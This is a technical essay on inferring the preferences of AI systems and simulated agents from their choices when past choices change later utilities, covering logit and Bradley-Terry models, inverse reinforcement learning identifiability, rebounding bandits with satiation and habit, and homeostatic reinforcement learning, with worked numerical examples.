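# Inferring an AI system's preferences when its past choices change what it values next

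## How preferences are inferred from choices, and what the methods assume

Preference inference means estimating what an agent values from its choices. Economists use it to study shoppers and travellers, and AI developers use it to turn human judgements into a training signal. Researchers have recently applied the same methods to AI systems to find out which answers, tasks or outcomes a system favours.

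An agent faces the same two options six times and picks A, A, B, A, B, A. Judging only by the count, it likes A somewhat more than B, because it picked A four times out of six. The order allows another interpretation. The agent went back to A immediately after each B, but after an A it picked A again only one time in three. An agent that liked A a great deal but tired of it quickly could easily make these six choices. The two interpretations lead to different predictions for the seventh choice. Based on the count, the chance of A is two in three, while an agent that has just had A and tires of it would probably pick B.

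Six choices are too few to show whether the order means anything. If the order is random, all fifteen arrangements of four As and two Bs are equally likely, and in six of them an A immediately follows every B. Chance alone would therefore produce this pattern 40% of the time. More data would help only if the observer's method took order into account, and the standard methods discard it.

### From choice shares to utilities

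These methods give each option a utility, a number that represents how much the agent's choices favour it. The number implies nothing about feeling. To connect utilities with choices that vary from one occasion to the next, most of them use the logit choice rule, under which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(x) = exp(u(x)) / [sum of exp(u(y)) over all available options y]

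Machine-learning researchers call the logit rule softmax. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from an agent that always takes its best option but whose utilities include small random shocks that the observer cannot see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the agent's choices follow the logit rule exactly. Utility is then measured relative to the size of the agent's own shocks, so utility gaps are not directly comparable between an erratic agent and a consistent one.

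With only two options on offer, the logit rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))]

Inference uses this formula in reverse. If an agent picks A in 73 of 100 choices, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. The estimated utility gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 1. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 2 means the agent picks A 88% of the time. The six choices above give odds of 2 and a gap of 0.69. If the choices are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 0.2 for the hundred choices and 0.9 for the six.

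The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Adding 5 to both changes no probability, so analysts cannot tell from choices between A and B whether the agent likes both options or dislikes both. They usually fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the utilities sum to zero.

The Bradley-Terry model makes stronger assumptions as the number of options grows. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs, and the model must fit all of them with 49 free parameters. If A beats B by a gap of 1 and B beats C by a gap of 1, then A has to beat C by 2. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested a weaker form of this requirement on seven open-weight language models, asking each to choose within every pair of fifty items on four subjects. The language models violated it far more often than random noise around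 a single ranking would allow. In one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues account for such cycles with a mixture model, in which the language model draws one of several internally consistent rankings for each comparison and chooses by it. They use "preferences" to mean only that the language models behave as if they had such rankings.

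The mixture does not use earlier choices. An agent's choices can therefore fail to fit a single fixed set of scores without being history-dependent, so a poor Bradley-Terry fit is weak evidence that past choices matter. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies a related limit in economists' consistency tests of language models. The results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject, and Rawat would use them to diagnose a trained system, but not to conclude that it has a stable utility function.

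### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many choices affect what happens later. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to accumulate reward, the utility it collects at each step. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, an observer tries to recover the reward from the agent's behaviour. The usual set-up specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The logit rule still applies, but the agent now compares actions by their immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows, and the observer sees only the effect of the total.

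This produces an ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove. If a robot walks down a corridor to a charging station, a reward at the station would explain the walk, but so would suitably sized rewards for each step towards it. Even a constant reward fits any behaviour by an agent that simply maximises reward, because it makes every action optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full extent of the ambiguity for agents that follow the logit rule. For any set of numbers chosen as the long-run values of the states, exactly one reward function yields both those values and the observed behaviour. With ten states and three actions, for example, there are thirty rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the behaviour supplies only twenty independent numbers, and ten degrees of freedom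 remain.

The choice among these rewards makes no difference while the agent stays in the same environment, but if the charging station moves, rewards that predicted the old behaviour equally well can predict different new behaviour. One way to narrow the choice is to assume that the reward of one action in each state is already known, which Rawat and Rust describe as "far from innocuous". Another is to watch the agent in two environments that work differently enough, or under two discount factors, which Cao and colleagues prove is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the reward is the same on both occasions. If what the agent did in the first environment altered its rewards in the second, the comparison would mix two different reward functions.

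### The stationarity assumption

All of these methods, in their standard form, treat utility as stationary. They write it as u(x), or as u(x, s) where s is the present situation. An agent that wants an umbrella only when it rains has a stationary utility in this sense. The alternative is

u(x, h), where h is the record of the agent's own earlier choices,

and stationarity is the assumption that u(x, h) = u(x, h′) for any two histories h and h′. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, builds the general theory on comparisons of this kind, in which an agent evaluates the same future plan after two different pasts. (Adding a summary of the past to s turns a history-dependent utility back into an ordinary one, provided that the analyst has the right summary.)

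In the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption keeps the scores fixed (Fang and colleagues call the model's utilities "static"). It also helps to justify the usual practice of treating comparisons as independent, so their order does not affect the estimate. If the agent picks A with probability p each time, the six choices have probability p⁴(1 − p)², as does any other sequence of four As and two Bs. An agent that chose A four times in a row and then B twice would receive the same estimate as the one that alternated.

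Economists assumed early on that preferences stay fixed over time. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, note that in the discounted utility model, the standard economic model of choice over time, the value of consumption in each period is "computed afresh". Afriat's theorem, a classic test of whether a list of purchases could come from a utility maximiser, assumes the same utility function in every period, as *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models* (2022) points out. AI research adopted the same assumption. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing alignment techniques model human preferences with one static reward function, although people's preferences change and AI systems can change them. They are concerned with humans whose values change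 under an AI assistant's influence, but when an AI system is making the choices, its own previous output can be the influence.

Nothing in the mathematics forces stationarity on the analyst. A household-purchase model in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) relaxes it with a single extra term:

utility of brand j = lasting taste for j + bonus if j was also the last purchase + random shock

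A positive bonus makes the household more likely to repeat itself, and a negative one would make it switch.

Two other patterns resemble this one but are distinct from it. First, utilities can drift over time regardless of what the agent has chosen, and some extensions of Bradley-Terry let each score vary over time to allow for this. Second, past choices can be evidence of what the agent wants without having affected the agent. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) points out that when tastes persist, earlier choices change the analyst's estimate of what the agent wants now. For example, someone who has always liked tea and bought it yesterday will probably buy it again today, even if yesterday's cup had no effect on them.

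### Satiation, habituation and habit formation

One way past choices can change utility is through satiation. An option loses value after the agent chooses it and regains that value as time passes without it, as a rich dinner appeals less after a heavy lunch. Baucells and Sarin model this with a satiation level y. After each period the new level is γ(y + x), where x is the amount consumed and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over. Consuming x is worth v(y + x) − v(y), where v is a curve that flattens as it rises. If v is the square root, γ is one half and y starts at 0, the first unit consumed is worth 1 and another unit in the next period is worth 0.52.

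Habituation means that an option yields less as the agent grows used to it, and that the loss recovers slowly or not at all. People whose incomes rise get used to better hotels, and a room that once delighted them becomes normal. This decline is not caused by fullness. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes laboratory work in which animals responded less and less within a session when the only payoff was a light coming on, which could not have made them full.

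With habit formation, choosing an option raises the value of choosing it again. Listening to classical music is a standard example. In choice data, satiation tends to produce alternation between options, habit formation long runs of the same option, and habituation a slow drift towards other options.

One mechanism can produce both habituation, where an agent gets less from an option over time, and habit formation, where it comes to prefer the option more strongly. Baucells and Sarin (2010), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation*, represent getting used to something as a reference level that gradually rises towards recent consumption, with utility depending on the distance above or below it. Suppose the reference level has risen from 0 to 0.5, and value is the square root of that distance, with a minus sign below the reference. One unit now yields 0.71 instead of 1, and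 going without yields −0.71 instead of 0. The agent gets less from the option than before, but the difference between having it and going without has grown from 1 to 1.41. Because choices reveal differences in value, an observer would see a stronger preference for the option and might conclude that it had become more rewarding.

### Where an AI system carries its past outputs

For an AI system's past choices to change its preferences, some trace of its earlier outputs must reach the next choice, which can happen in three main ways.

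A language model's past choices can affect its later ones through the context window, the text the model can read while it produces its next output. In a running session, that text includes the model's earlier answers. A new session starts without them unless software has saved notes and loads them back in. In other agents, past choices change internal variables that represent needs. For example, a simulated animal might have an energy level that falls with every step and rises when it eats, and its designers can make food more rewarding when the level is low. Past choices can also affect later ones through the weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. If developers train a model on its own outputs, those outputs can shift its later choices even when the context window contains no record of them.

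The AI memory surveys *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) and *MAPLE* (2026) similarly distinguish between memory held as readable text, parametric memory in a model's weights, and latent memory in its hidden states. Need variables are closest to latent memory, although a designer usually adds them deliberately and can read their values directly.

The routes by which past choices affect later ones differ in how long the effect lasts and how an experimenter can remove it. Starting a fresh session clears the context, and *MAPLE* notes that latent memory typically disappears at the same point. An experimenter can reset a need variable to its starting value. Changes to the weights survive every restart, and undoing them requires loading an earlier copy of the model. Comparing a fresh session with a running one can therefore show how earlier answers in the context affect choices, but not how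 changes to the weights do, because both sessions use the same weights.

### Other reasons for a choice to change

Even proof that a system's past choices affect its later ones does not show that its utility changed. For example, an AI assistant that can search either of two databases might use the first for ten queries and then switch to the second. The query log would look the same under any of four explanations. The first database may have lost value for the assistant through repetition, which is a change in utility. The ten searches may have taught it that the first database is out of date, which is a change in belief. It may have used up its quota there, which is a change in what it can do. Or its instructions may ask for a variety of sources, so the same instruction that allowed the first database now favors the second.

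Beliefs have received the most attention. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. The detour suggests that they like noodles if they thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if they knew it was closed. The paper's method estimates beliefs, planning errors and preferences together, and the result can contradict a simple count of choices. In one example, an agent eats at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three, yet the method gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café, because one of the doughnut visits looks like a lapse on the way there.

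For agents with a history, the effects of past experience on beliefs must likewise be separated from its effects on preferences. Haskell splits an agent's memory into a part that shapes its predictions and a part that shapes its tastes, and shows that the two can be separated only under extra conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly distinguishes between people's preferences shifting because they are better informed and genuine changes in their values. With language models, the effects of instructions must be separated from preferences as carefully as those of beliefs. A model that has just written about volcanoes and now picks another topic may be following a request for variety much earlier in its context, but an observer who sees only the sequence of topics would record the change as satiation.

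## A simulated chooser that tires of what it picks

Nobody can look up the true utilities of a shopper or a language model, so it is hard to tell when a method has inferred them wrongly. A simulated agent's utilities are written in its code, so an analyst can make them depend on past choices in a known way, let the agent choose, fit a stationary model to its choices, and compare the inferred utilities with the true ones. The agent learns no facts and follows no instructions, and nothing else changes, so any change in its choices comes from its utilities.

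### The rebounding bandit

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) provides a suitable agent. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision maker repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Each option's reward usually comes from a fixed distribution, but in a rebounding bandit the reward drops after the option has been picked recently and recovers while it goes unpicked. The paper is about recommender systems, such as a music service choosing songs for a listener who tires of them. In the examples below, the agent chooses for itself, but the equations are the same.

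Each option has its own stock s, which starts at zero and sums up the agent's past use of it:

value now = b − λs

next stock = γ(s + 1) if the agent chose the option, and γs if it did not

Here b is the base value and λ sets how much the stock matters. The stock follows the same rule as Baucells and Sarin's satiation level, with γ again the share that carries over, but value now falls linearly as the stock rises. The worked examples leave out the small random disturbance that Liu and colleagues add to the stock at each step.

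With b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, an option that the agent picks every time is worth 3, then 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Each loss is half the one before. If the agent then stops picking the option, its stock halves at every step and its value rises back towards 3.

### Satiation hides a preference

Suppose A has these values and B is always worth 1.2. The agent is short-sighted, so it takes whichever option is worth more at that moment.

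| Step | Stock of A | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.20 | A |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.20 | B |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.88 | 1.20 | A |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.20 | B |
| 6 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 1.20 | A |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.20 | B |

From step 3 onwards the agent alternates between A and B, because A's value settles at about 1 just after use and about 2 after a step of rest, and B's value of 1.2 lies between the two. Over a long record the agent picks each option half the time, so a stationary logit fit estimates the utility gap as zero. But a rested agent values A at 3 and B at 1.2, and would pick A every time if it were restarted before each choice.

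More data does not help, because the only sign that A is worth much more than B is the pair of As at the start, and a longer record gives that pair less weight. The agent would end up alternating if B were worth anything between 1 and 2, so an observer who relied on choice share would report a tie whether B was worth 1.1 or 1.9.

The stationary fit also predicts badly when there are new options. Suppose the agent can now choose an option C that is always worth 1.6. The agent still picks A when A has rested, because A is then worth about 2. When the agent has just used A, it picks C instead of B. C therefore takes all of B's share and none of A's, and the long-run shares are 50% for A, 50% for C and nothing for B.

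A stationary logit model cannot produce this result because it has a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is on offer. A and B were equally likely before C arrived, so they must stay equally likely, and if C takes half the choices, A and B must get a quarter each. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, explains the property with an example in which commuters choose between a car and a blue bus until the operator adds a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one. The new bus should draw its riders from the old one, but under the logit rule it also draws them from the car. The rule fails there because the buses are alike, whereas B and C, which need not be alike, compete because the agent wants either of them only while A recovers.

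Choices between pairs look just as strange. Over long records A ties with B, A ties with C, and C beats B every time. In a Bradley-Terry model the two ties would force B and C to be equal. The mixture model that Chawla and colleagues use for language models would fit these shares perfectly with only two rankings, A over C over B and C over B over A, each drawn half the time. The mixture and this agent would differ only in the order of their choices. The mixture draws a new ranking at each choice, so after picking A it would pick A again half the time, whereas this agent never picks A twice in a row once it has settled down.

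### When short-sighted choice is best

Liu and colleagues call the short-sighted rule greedy. They prove that it earns the highest possible total when there are no random disturbances and all options have the same base value, λ and γ. The greedy agent then takes the options in a fixed rotation, so an agent can seem to value variety for its own sake when it does not.

When the options differ, greedy choice can earn less than planning ahead. In the example with A and B, alternating earns an average of 1.6 per step, while taking A once and then B twice earns 1.66, because A recovers to 2.57 before each use. An agent that plans around its satiation could therefore choose A only a third of the time, even with the same utilities as a greedy agent. Computing the best sequence is slow, however. With five options and thirty steps, it took Liu and colleagues 1,610 seconds, while planning in blocks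 of up to fifteen steps took less than two seconds and earned nearly as much.

### Habit manufactures a preference

Changing one sign turns the satiating agent into one that forms habits:

value now = b + λs

Liu and colleagues leave this case, which they describe as brand loyalty, for future work. Suppose A and B both have a base value of 1, with λ = 3 and γ = 0.5 as before. Because the values are equal, the agent makes its first choice at random. If it picks A, then A is worth 2.5 at the next step, 3.25 at the one after, and eventually close to 4, while B stays at 1 and is never picked.

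When one option is chosen every time, no finite utility gap fits the record, so the estimate grows with the length of the record. A common correction adds half a choice to each option's count. With it, the estimated gap in favour of A is 3.7 after 20 choices and 6.0 after 200.

The agent now values A more than B, so the stationary fit predicts its next choice correctly. But the observer would be wrong to use the fit to predict what the agent would do after a restart, or to conclude that A has some quality B lacks. If the observer restarts the agent a hundred times, about fifty runs will settle on A and fifty on B. Someone who saw only the hundred records would probably think they came from two groups of agents with opposite tastes.

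Satiation and habit can also coexist in one population and partly cancel. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested whether people's enjoyment depends on the order in which they see things. Participants read fifty comics from five series and rated each from 1 to 9. Forty participants saw the series in rotation, and 38 saw all ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if preferences were stationary, their average ratings for each series should differ only by chance. For three of the five series, they differed by more than that. The largest difference was 0.57 points, in favour of the rotation.

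The effect of order depended on how often participants read comics. Those who did not read comics every day rated all five series 0.55 to 1.48 points higher in rotation, while daily readers rated all five 0.39 to 0.69 points higher in blocks. These opposite effects almost cancelled for the office comics, leaving an overall difference of 0.05 points. The experiment shows that order matters, but not exactly why. In the blocked version, each series appeared in one stretch of the session, so tiredness with the whole task could have affected some series more than others.

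### Adding the stock to the logit rule

The repair is to give the fitted model the term it lacks. For the satiating agent choosing between A and B, the logit rule becomes

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(g − λs))]

where g is the utility gap when A is fully rested and s is A's current stock. The analyst does not need to observe the stock. Given a value of γ, the record of choices determines it at every step, so it can enter the regression like any other explanatory variable. If γ is unknown, the analyst can try a range of values and keep the one that makes the observed choices most probable.

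This example adds logit noise to the agent from the first example, with g = 1.8 and λ = 3. In the long run the agent picks A about 54% of the time, and the stationary fit gives a gap of 0.16. A fit that includes the stock recovers the true g and λ. With 1,000 choices and a known γ, the standard error is about 0.18 for g and 0.30 for λ. With 100 choices, the standard errors rise to about 0.56 and 0.94, small enough to detect the satiation in most records but too large to measure it well. Estimating γ as well would make the standard errors larger.

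Noise in the agent's choices helps in estimating the sizes of g and λ. In the noiseless record, the agent takes A whenever its stock is 0.5 or less and B whenever it is 0.67 or more, so it must be indifferent at some stock between the two (the true figure is 0.6). This gives the ratio of g to λ but not the size of either. When an agent sometimes picks the less valuable option, how often it does so indicates how large the difference in value is. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the same problem in psychology experiments. Once people almost always choose the better option, very different model settings produce nearly the same behaviour, and fitting the model can't distinguish them. They advise researchers to simulate agents with known settings first and check that the fitting procedure recovers them.

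Noise also makes it possible to distinguish a habit from a fixed taste. When the habit-forming agent has settled on A, the gap in value is 3, and with logit noise it picks A 95% of the time, as would an agent with a fixed taste of the same size. If the habit-forming agent then picks B once, A's stock falls from 1 to 0.5 and B's rises from 0 to 0.5, so its next choice is equally likely to be A or B, whereas the agent with the fixed taste still has a 95% chance of picking A after choosing B. But a short record may not contain any B choices. A settled habit produces twenty As in a row 38% of the time, and such a record fits either explanation.

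Researchers used stock terms long before anyone applied them to AI systems. *A Logit Model of Brand Choice Calibrated on Scanner Data* (Guadagni and Little, 1983) included a measure of brand loyalty in its model of coffee purchases. Wilson and Collins describe a "choice kernel", a running record of recent choices. Each option's value moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 when a person picks that option and towards 0 otherwise. This value equals the stock multiplied by a constant, which is 1 when γ is 0.5.

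### What a stock term can mistake for history

A stock term can be significant even when past choices have not changed the agent's utility. In *Computational modeling of choice-induced preference change*, Zhu, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) asked 48 students which they preferred in each of the 105 possible pairs of fifteen unfamiliar shapes. In their best-fitting model, every shape starts with the same value, which rises when the shape is chosen and falls when it is rejected. On average, this model assigned a probability of 59% to the student's actual choice, compared with 49% for a simpler model based on how often the student had chosen each shape before.

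The researchers had checked that they could recover the model's settings from simulated choices, and the correlations between true and recovered values were all above 0.77. But all the models they compared assumed that the students liked the fifteen shapes equally at the start, so the model would count a student's lasting taste for rounded shapes as an effect of earlier choices. The experimenters reduced this risk by picking unfamiliar shapes, but students could still have preferred some of them from the start.

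Fader (1993) similarly objected that the loyalty measure in household purchase models cannot properly separate lasting differences between households from changes over time. Surveys have a further difficulty. *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (2026) fits a term for the previous choice to a Swiss survey about hypothetical journeys. Respondents who had just chosen the car or the train were much more likely to choose it again. Since nobody had travelled anywhere, the paper interprets this as inertia from one survey question to the next.

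Leaving out the choice history can be just as misleading. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, studied tasks in which people learn by trial and error which of two options pays more. Earlier research had found that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. Sugawara and Katahira simulated agents that learned equally from both but tended to repeat their choices. When they fitted a model with no term for past choices, these agents wrongly appeared to learn more from good surprises. Adding a decaying record of past choices greatly reduced the error. Conversely, when the simulated agents learned unequally but had no tendency to repeat, fitting a model that had only the choice record made them appear to have one.

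They also fitted the models to data from real people, 143 in each of two versions of the task. The apparent learning bias disappeared when the model included a gradually decaying record of past choices, but remained when it included only the most recent one. A single "same as last time" term may likewise omit much of the history of an agent whose stock carries over from step to step.

The analyst also has to decide what the stock measures. Liu and colleagues give each option its own stock, but they point out that a diner who is sick of one pizzeria would probably avoid other pizzerias too. The food-choice model in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) deals with this by keeping stocks of attributes such as salt and sugar. Every meal adds its salt and sugar to the same stocks, whichever dish it was.

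*Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (2023) uses a model in which a single state, which depends on past choices, multiplies the reward of every option. Changes in this state can leave choices unaffected. If the state doubles, A and B both become worth twice as much, and a short-sighted agent without noise keeps choosing the same one. With logit noise, the doubled gap between A and B makes the agent's choices more consistent, and an observer could easily mistake this for a change in how carefully it chooses.

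### Measuring satiation directly

An observer who can control what the agent receives does not have to wait for informative choices. Liu and colleagues estimate satiation by using one option many times in a row and recording the reward each time. The stock is zero at the first use, so the first reward equals the base value. For each later use they calculate the drop, meaning the first reward minus the current one. Successive drops follow a straight line:

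next drop = γ × current drop + λγ + random disturbance

The slope of the line gives γ, and dividing the intercept by the slope gives λ. For option A without noise, the rewards are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so the drops from the first reward are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. The slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 1.5, which gives γ = 0.5 and λ = 3.

With random disturbances, the estimates are no longer exact. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a long enough run of uses, the errors in γ and λ shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of uses, with high probability. Halving the errors takes about four times as many uses. Simulations with five options matched this rate. The paper's full procedure, Explore-Estimate-Plan, devotes roughly T^(2/3) of its T steps to repeated use, then plans ahead with the resulting estimates. Its total loss, measured against the best schedules over short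 planning windows, grows at most as fast as T^(2/3) log T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T increases.

The method works only if the agent starts rested. Suppose the agent from the first example has already been alternating, and the observer begins when A is worth 2. Repeated use then gives 2, 1 and 0.5. The drops are 0, 1 and 1.5, so the slope is still 0.5, but the intercept is now 1. The observer would infer the correct γ but would put both the base value and λ at 2, when each is 3. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) does not assume a rested start. It treats each option's initial state as unknown, but assumes that the rule for how the states change is known.

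A larger obstacle to using this method for preference inference is that it needs the rewards as numbers, and a record of choices shows only which option the agent took. In *Taste for Variety*, Puig (2022) solves this by offering the agent money. After a given history, the experimenter raises or lowers the sum until the agent is indifferent between the money and the option. Repeating this after different histories shows how the option's value changes, provided that money itself does not satiate, which Puig assumes.

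The same approach works for the rebounding bandit with any yardstick whose value the experimenter can adjust and the agent's choices don't change. A rested agent would be indifferent between A and a yardstick worth 3. The matching yardstick would be worth 1.5 after one use of A, and 2.25 after one use and one step of rest. The first use therefore lowers A's value by 1.5, and a step of rest halves that loss, so γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5/0.5 = 3. These three measurements recover the whole model from choices alone. The experimenter has to restore the agent to the right history before each measurement, since taking A during a test adds to the agent's stock.

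A fourth measurement can show whether the model has the right form. In the rebounding bandit, γ governs both how the stock builds up and how it fades. Puig objects that most models of satiation similarly link these rates without good reason. In Puig's own model, each use multiplies an option's value by one factor, and each step of rest multiplies it by another until it returns to its original level. With factors of 0.5 for use and 1.5 for rest, that model fits the first three measurements just as well. But after a second step of rest, it predicts that A will be worth 3 again, while the rebounding bandit predicts 2.625.

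## Reinforcement-learning agents with internal needs

The rebounding bandit's equations lower an option's value after each use. In other simulated agents, a similar decline comes from internal needs. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines an animal's reward as how much an outcome reduces the animal's needs. Researchers have since trained artificial agents on rewards of this kind.

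### Reward as relief

Each need belongs to an internal variable, such as energy or temperature, with a setpoint at which the agent lacks nothing. The drive, D, is one number for how far all the variables together are from their setpoints. If h stands for the variables before an action and h′ for the variables after it, then

reward = D(h) − D(h′)

Suppose the agent's energy is 0.8 below its setpoint, a meal restores 0.4, and the drive is the square of that distance. The first meal lowers the drive from 0.64 to 0.16, which gives a reward of 0.48. The second earns 0.16. The third takes the agent past its setpoint and earns −0.16. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same reversal in animals, where a nutrient rewards a hungry animal and punishes an overfed one.

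With a squared drive, the value of a meal falls linearly as the agent eats, just as an option's value in the rebounding bandit falls linearly as its stock grows. An option in the bandit recovers only up to its base value, but hunger can keep growing until the agent eats.

Needs can also affect each other. Keramati and Gutkin add up powers of the distances and then take a root of the sum, so a strong need reduces the value of relieving a different one. If the drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers, relieving a thirst of 1 is worth 1 to an agent that is not hungry, but only 0.41 to an agent whose hunger is also 1. A stock that counted only past drinks would not capture this effect, because the value of water also depends on what the agent has eaten.

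Agents can also differ internally and still receive the same rewards. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for eating it. For a squared drive and one size of meal, they show that this is equivalent to raising the setpoint or making the agent underestimate its own energy. In the example above, a bonus of 0.16 per meal has the same effect as raising the setpoint by 0.2. Meals of another size could distinguish the bonus from the higher setpoint. If a meal restored 0.8, the higher setpoint would add 0.32 to its reward, while the bonus would still add only 0.16. But a higher setpoint and an underestimated energy level would give the same rewards for meals of every size.

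### What the rewards add up to

If the drive falls from 0.64 to 0.16, rises to 0.36 and falls to 0.04, the rewards are 0.48, −0.20 and 0.32. They add up to 0.60, the starting drive minus the final drive. The drives in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. An agent therefore cannot increase its total reward by letting its needs grow and relieving them again, because the growth subtracts as much reward as the relief adds.

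Discounting makes the cancellation incomplete. (In this section γ is the discount factor, not the share of a stock that carries over.) Over an episode of T steps, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)[D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_(T−1)] − γ^(T−1) D_T

Keramati and Gutkin consider paths that end at the setpoint, where the last term is zero. The starting drive is fixed, so the agent maximises its reward by minimising the discounted sum of drives. When γ is exactly 1, the bracketed term disappears and all paths with the same final drive give the same total reward, including one on which the agent nearly starves.

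### What optimal behaviour reveals about needs

The reward for a single step splits in the same way:

D(h) − D(h′) = [D(h) − γD(h′)] − (1 − γ)D(h′)

The part in square brackets is an example of potential-based shaping. A designer gives each state any number, called its potential, then adds γ times the next state's potential to the reward and subtracts the current state's potential. Here the potential is −D. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so step-by-step rewards could explain the robot's walk to its charging station just as well as a reward at the station itself.

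The remaining term is a penalty of (1 − γ) times the drive left after each step. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an action lowers the drive by 0.5 for the next twenty steps, after which the drive returns to the level it would have had without the action. The agent receives a reward of 0.5 immediately but loses all but 0.09 of it when the drive rises again. An optimal agent that also has a task will make a detour for this relief only if the detour reduces its task reward by less than 0.09.

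As γ approaches 1 in an episode of fixed length, the penalty vanishes. If the final drive doesn't count either, an optimal agent with needs does the task as well as an agent without needs. Its needs affect only which of the equally good ways of doing the task it chooses, so an observer learns almost nothing about them. This changes when the agent has no other reward. The factor (1 − γ) then scales all its penalties equally, so for any γ below 1 its best behaviour still keeps the drive low, and everything it does reflects its needs.

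Noise in the choices helped to recover the bandit's satiation, but it cannot reveal a shaping term. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that shaping raises or lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so logit choice probabilities don't change. The penalty does change them, but only slightly. With logit noise of the standard size, an advantage of 0.09 turns an even choice into one of about 52 to 48, and an observer would need roughly 2,000 such choices to detect the difference.

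For the same reason, an observer cannot tell whether the agent earns reward for relief or loses a little reward at every moment of need. A reward of D(h) − D(h′) and a penalty of (1 − γ)D(h′) differ only by a shaping term. Behaviour in one environment cannot distinguish the two, a result of Cao and colleagues that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends to continuous states, such as energy levels. Observing the agent in a second environment can help, but *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this fails whenever shaping can turn one candidate reward into the other in both environments. That is the case here if rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, because the shaping term depends only on the needs before and after the step. Moving the food or redrawing the maze would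 then not distinguish the two rewards.

The end of an episode is more informative. An agent that earns reward for relief gains the full 0.5 by relieving a need on the last step, since the need has no time to grow back, whereas an agent that loses reward for its remaining needs gains only 0.005. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accordingly require the potential to be zero in terminal states, although a drive can be nonzero there. They also show that logit choices between short fragments of behaviour determine the reward for every transition that can occur. Such choices would distinguish the two agents, provided the observer can offer them.

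The observer also needs the right discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.99 would be indifferent between the relief in the example and an immediate reward of 0.09. An observer who assumed γ = 0.9 would expect the relief to be worth 0.44, and would conclude that the needs have only about a fifth of their true weight. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that rewards that explain behaviour equally well at one discount factor can lead to different optimal behaviour at another.

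### Agents that could reset their needs

These results describe optimal agents, but an agent with needs may never learn to behave optimally. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a shaping reward has the same effect on a learner's updates as changing its initial estimates of what its actions are worth. Shaping can therefore change what an agent does while it learns, even though it doesn't change which behavior is optimal.

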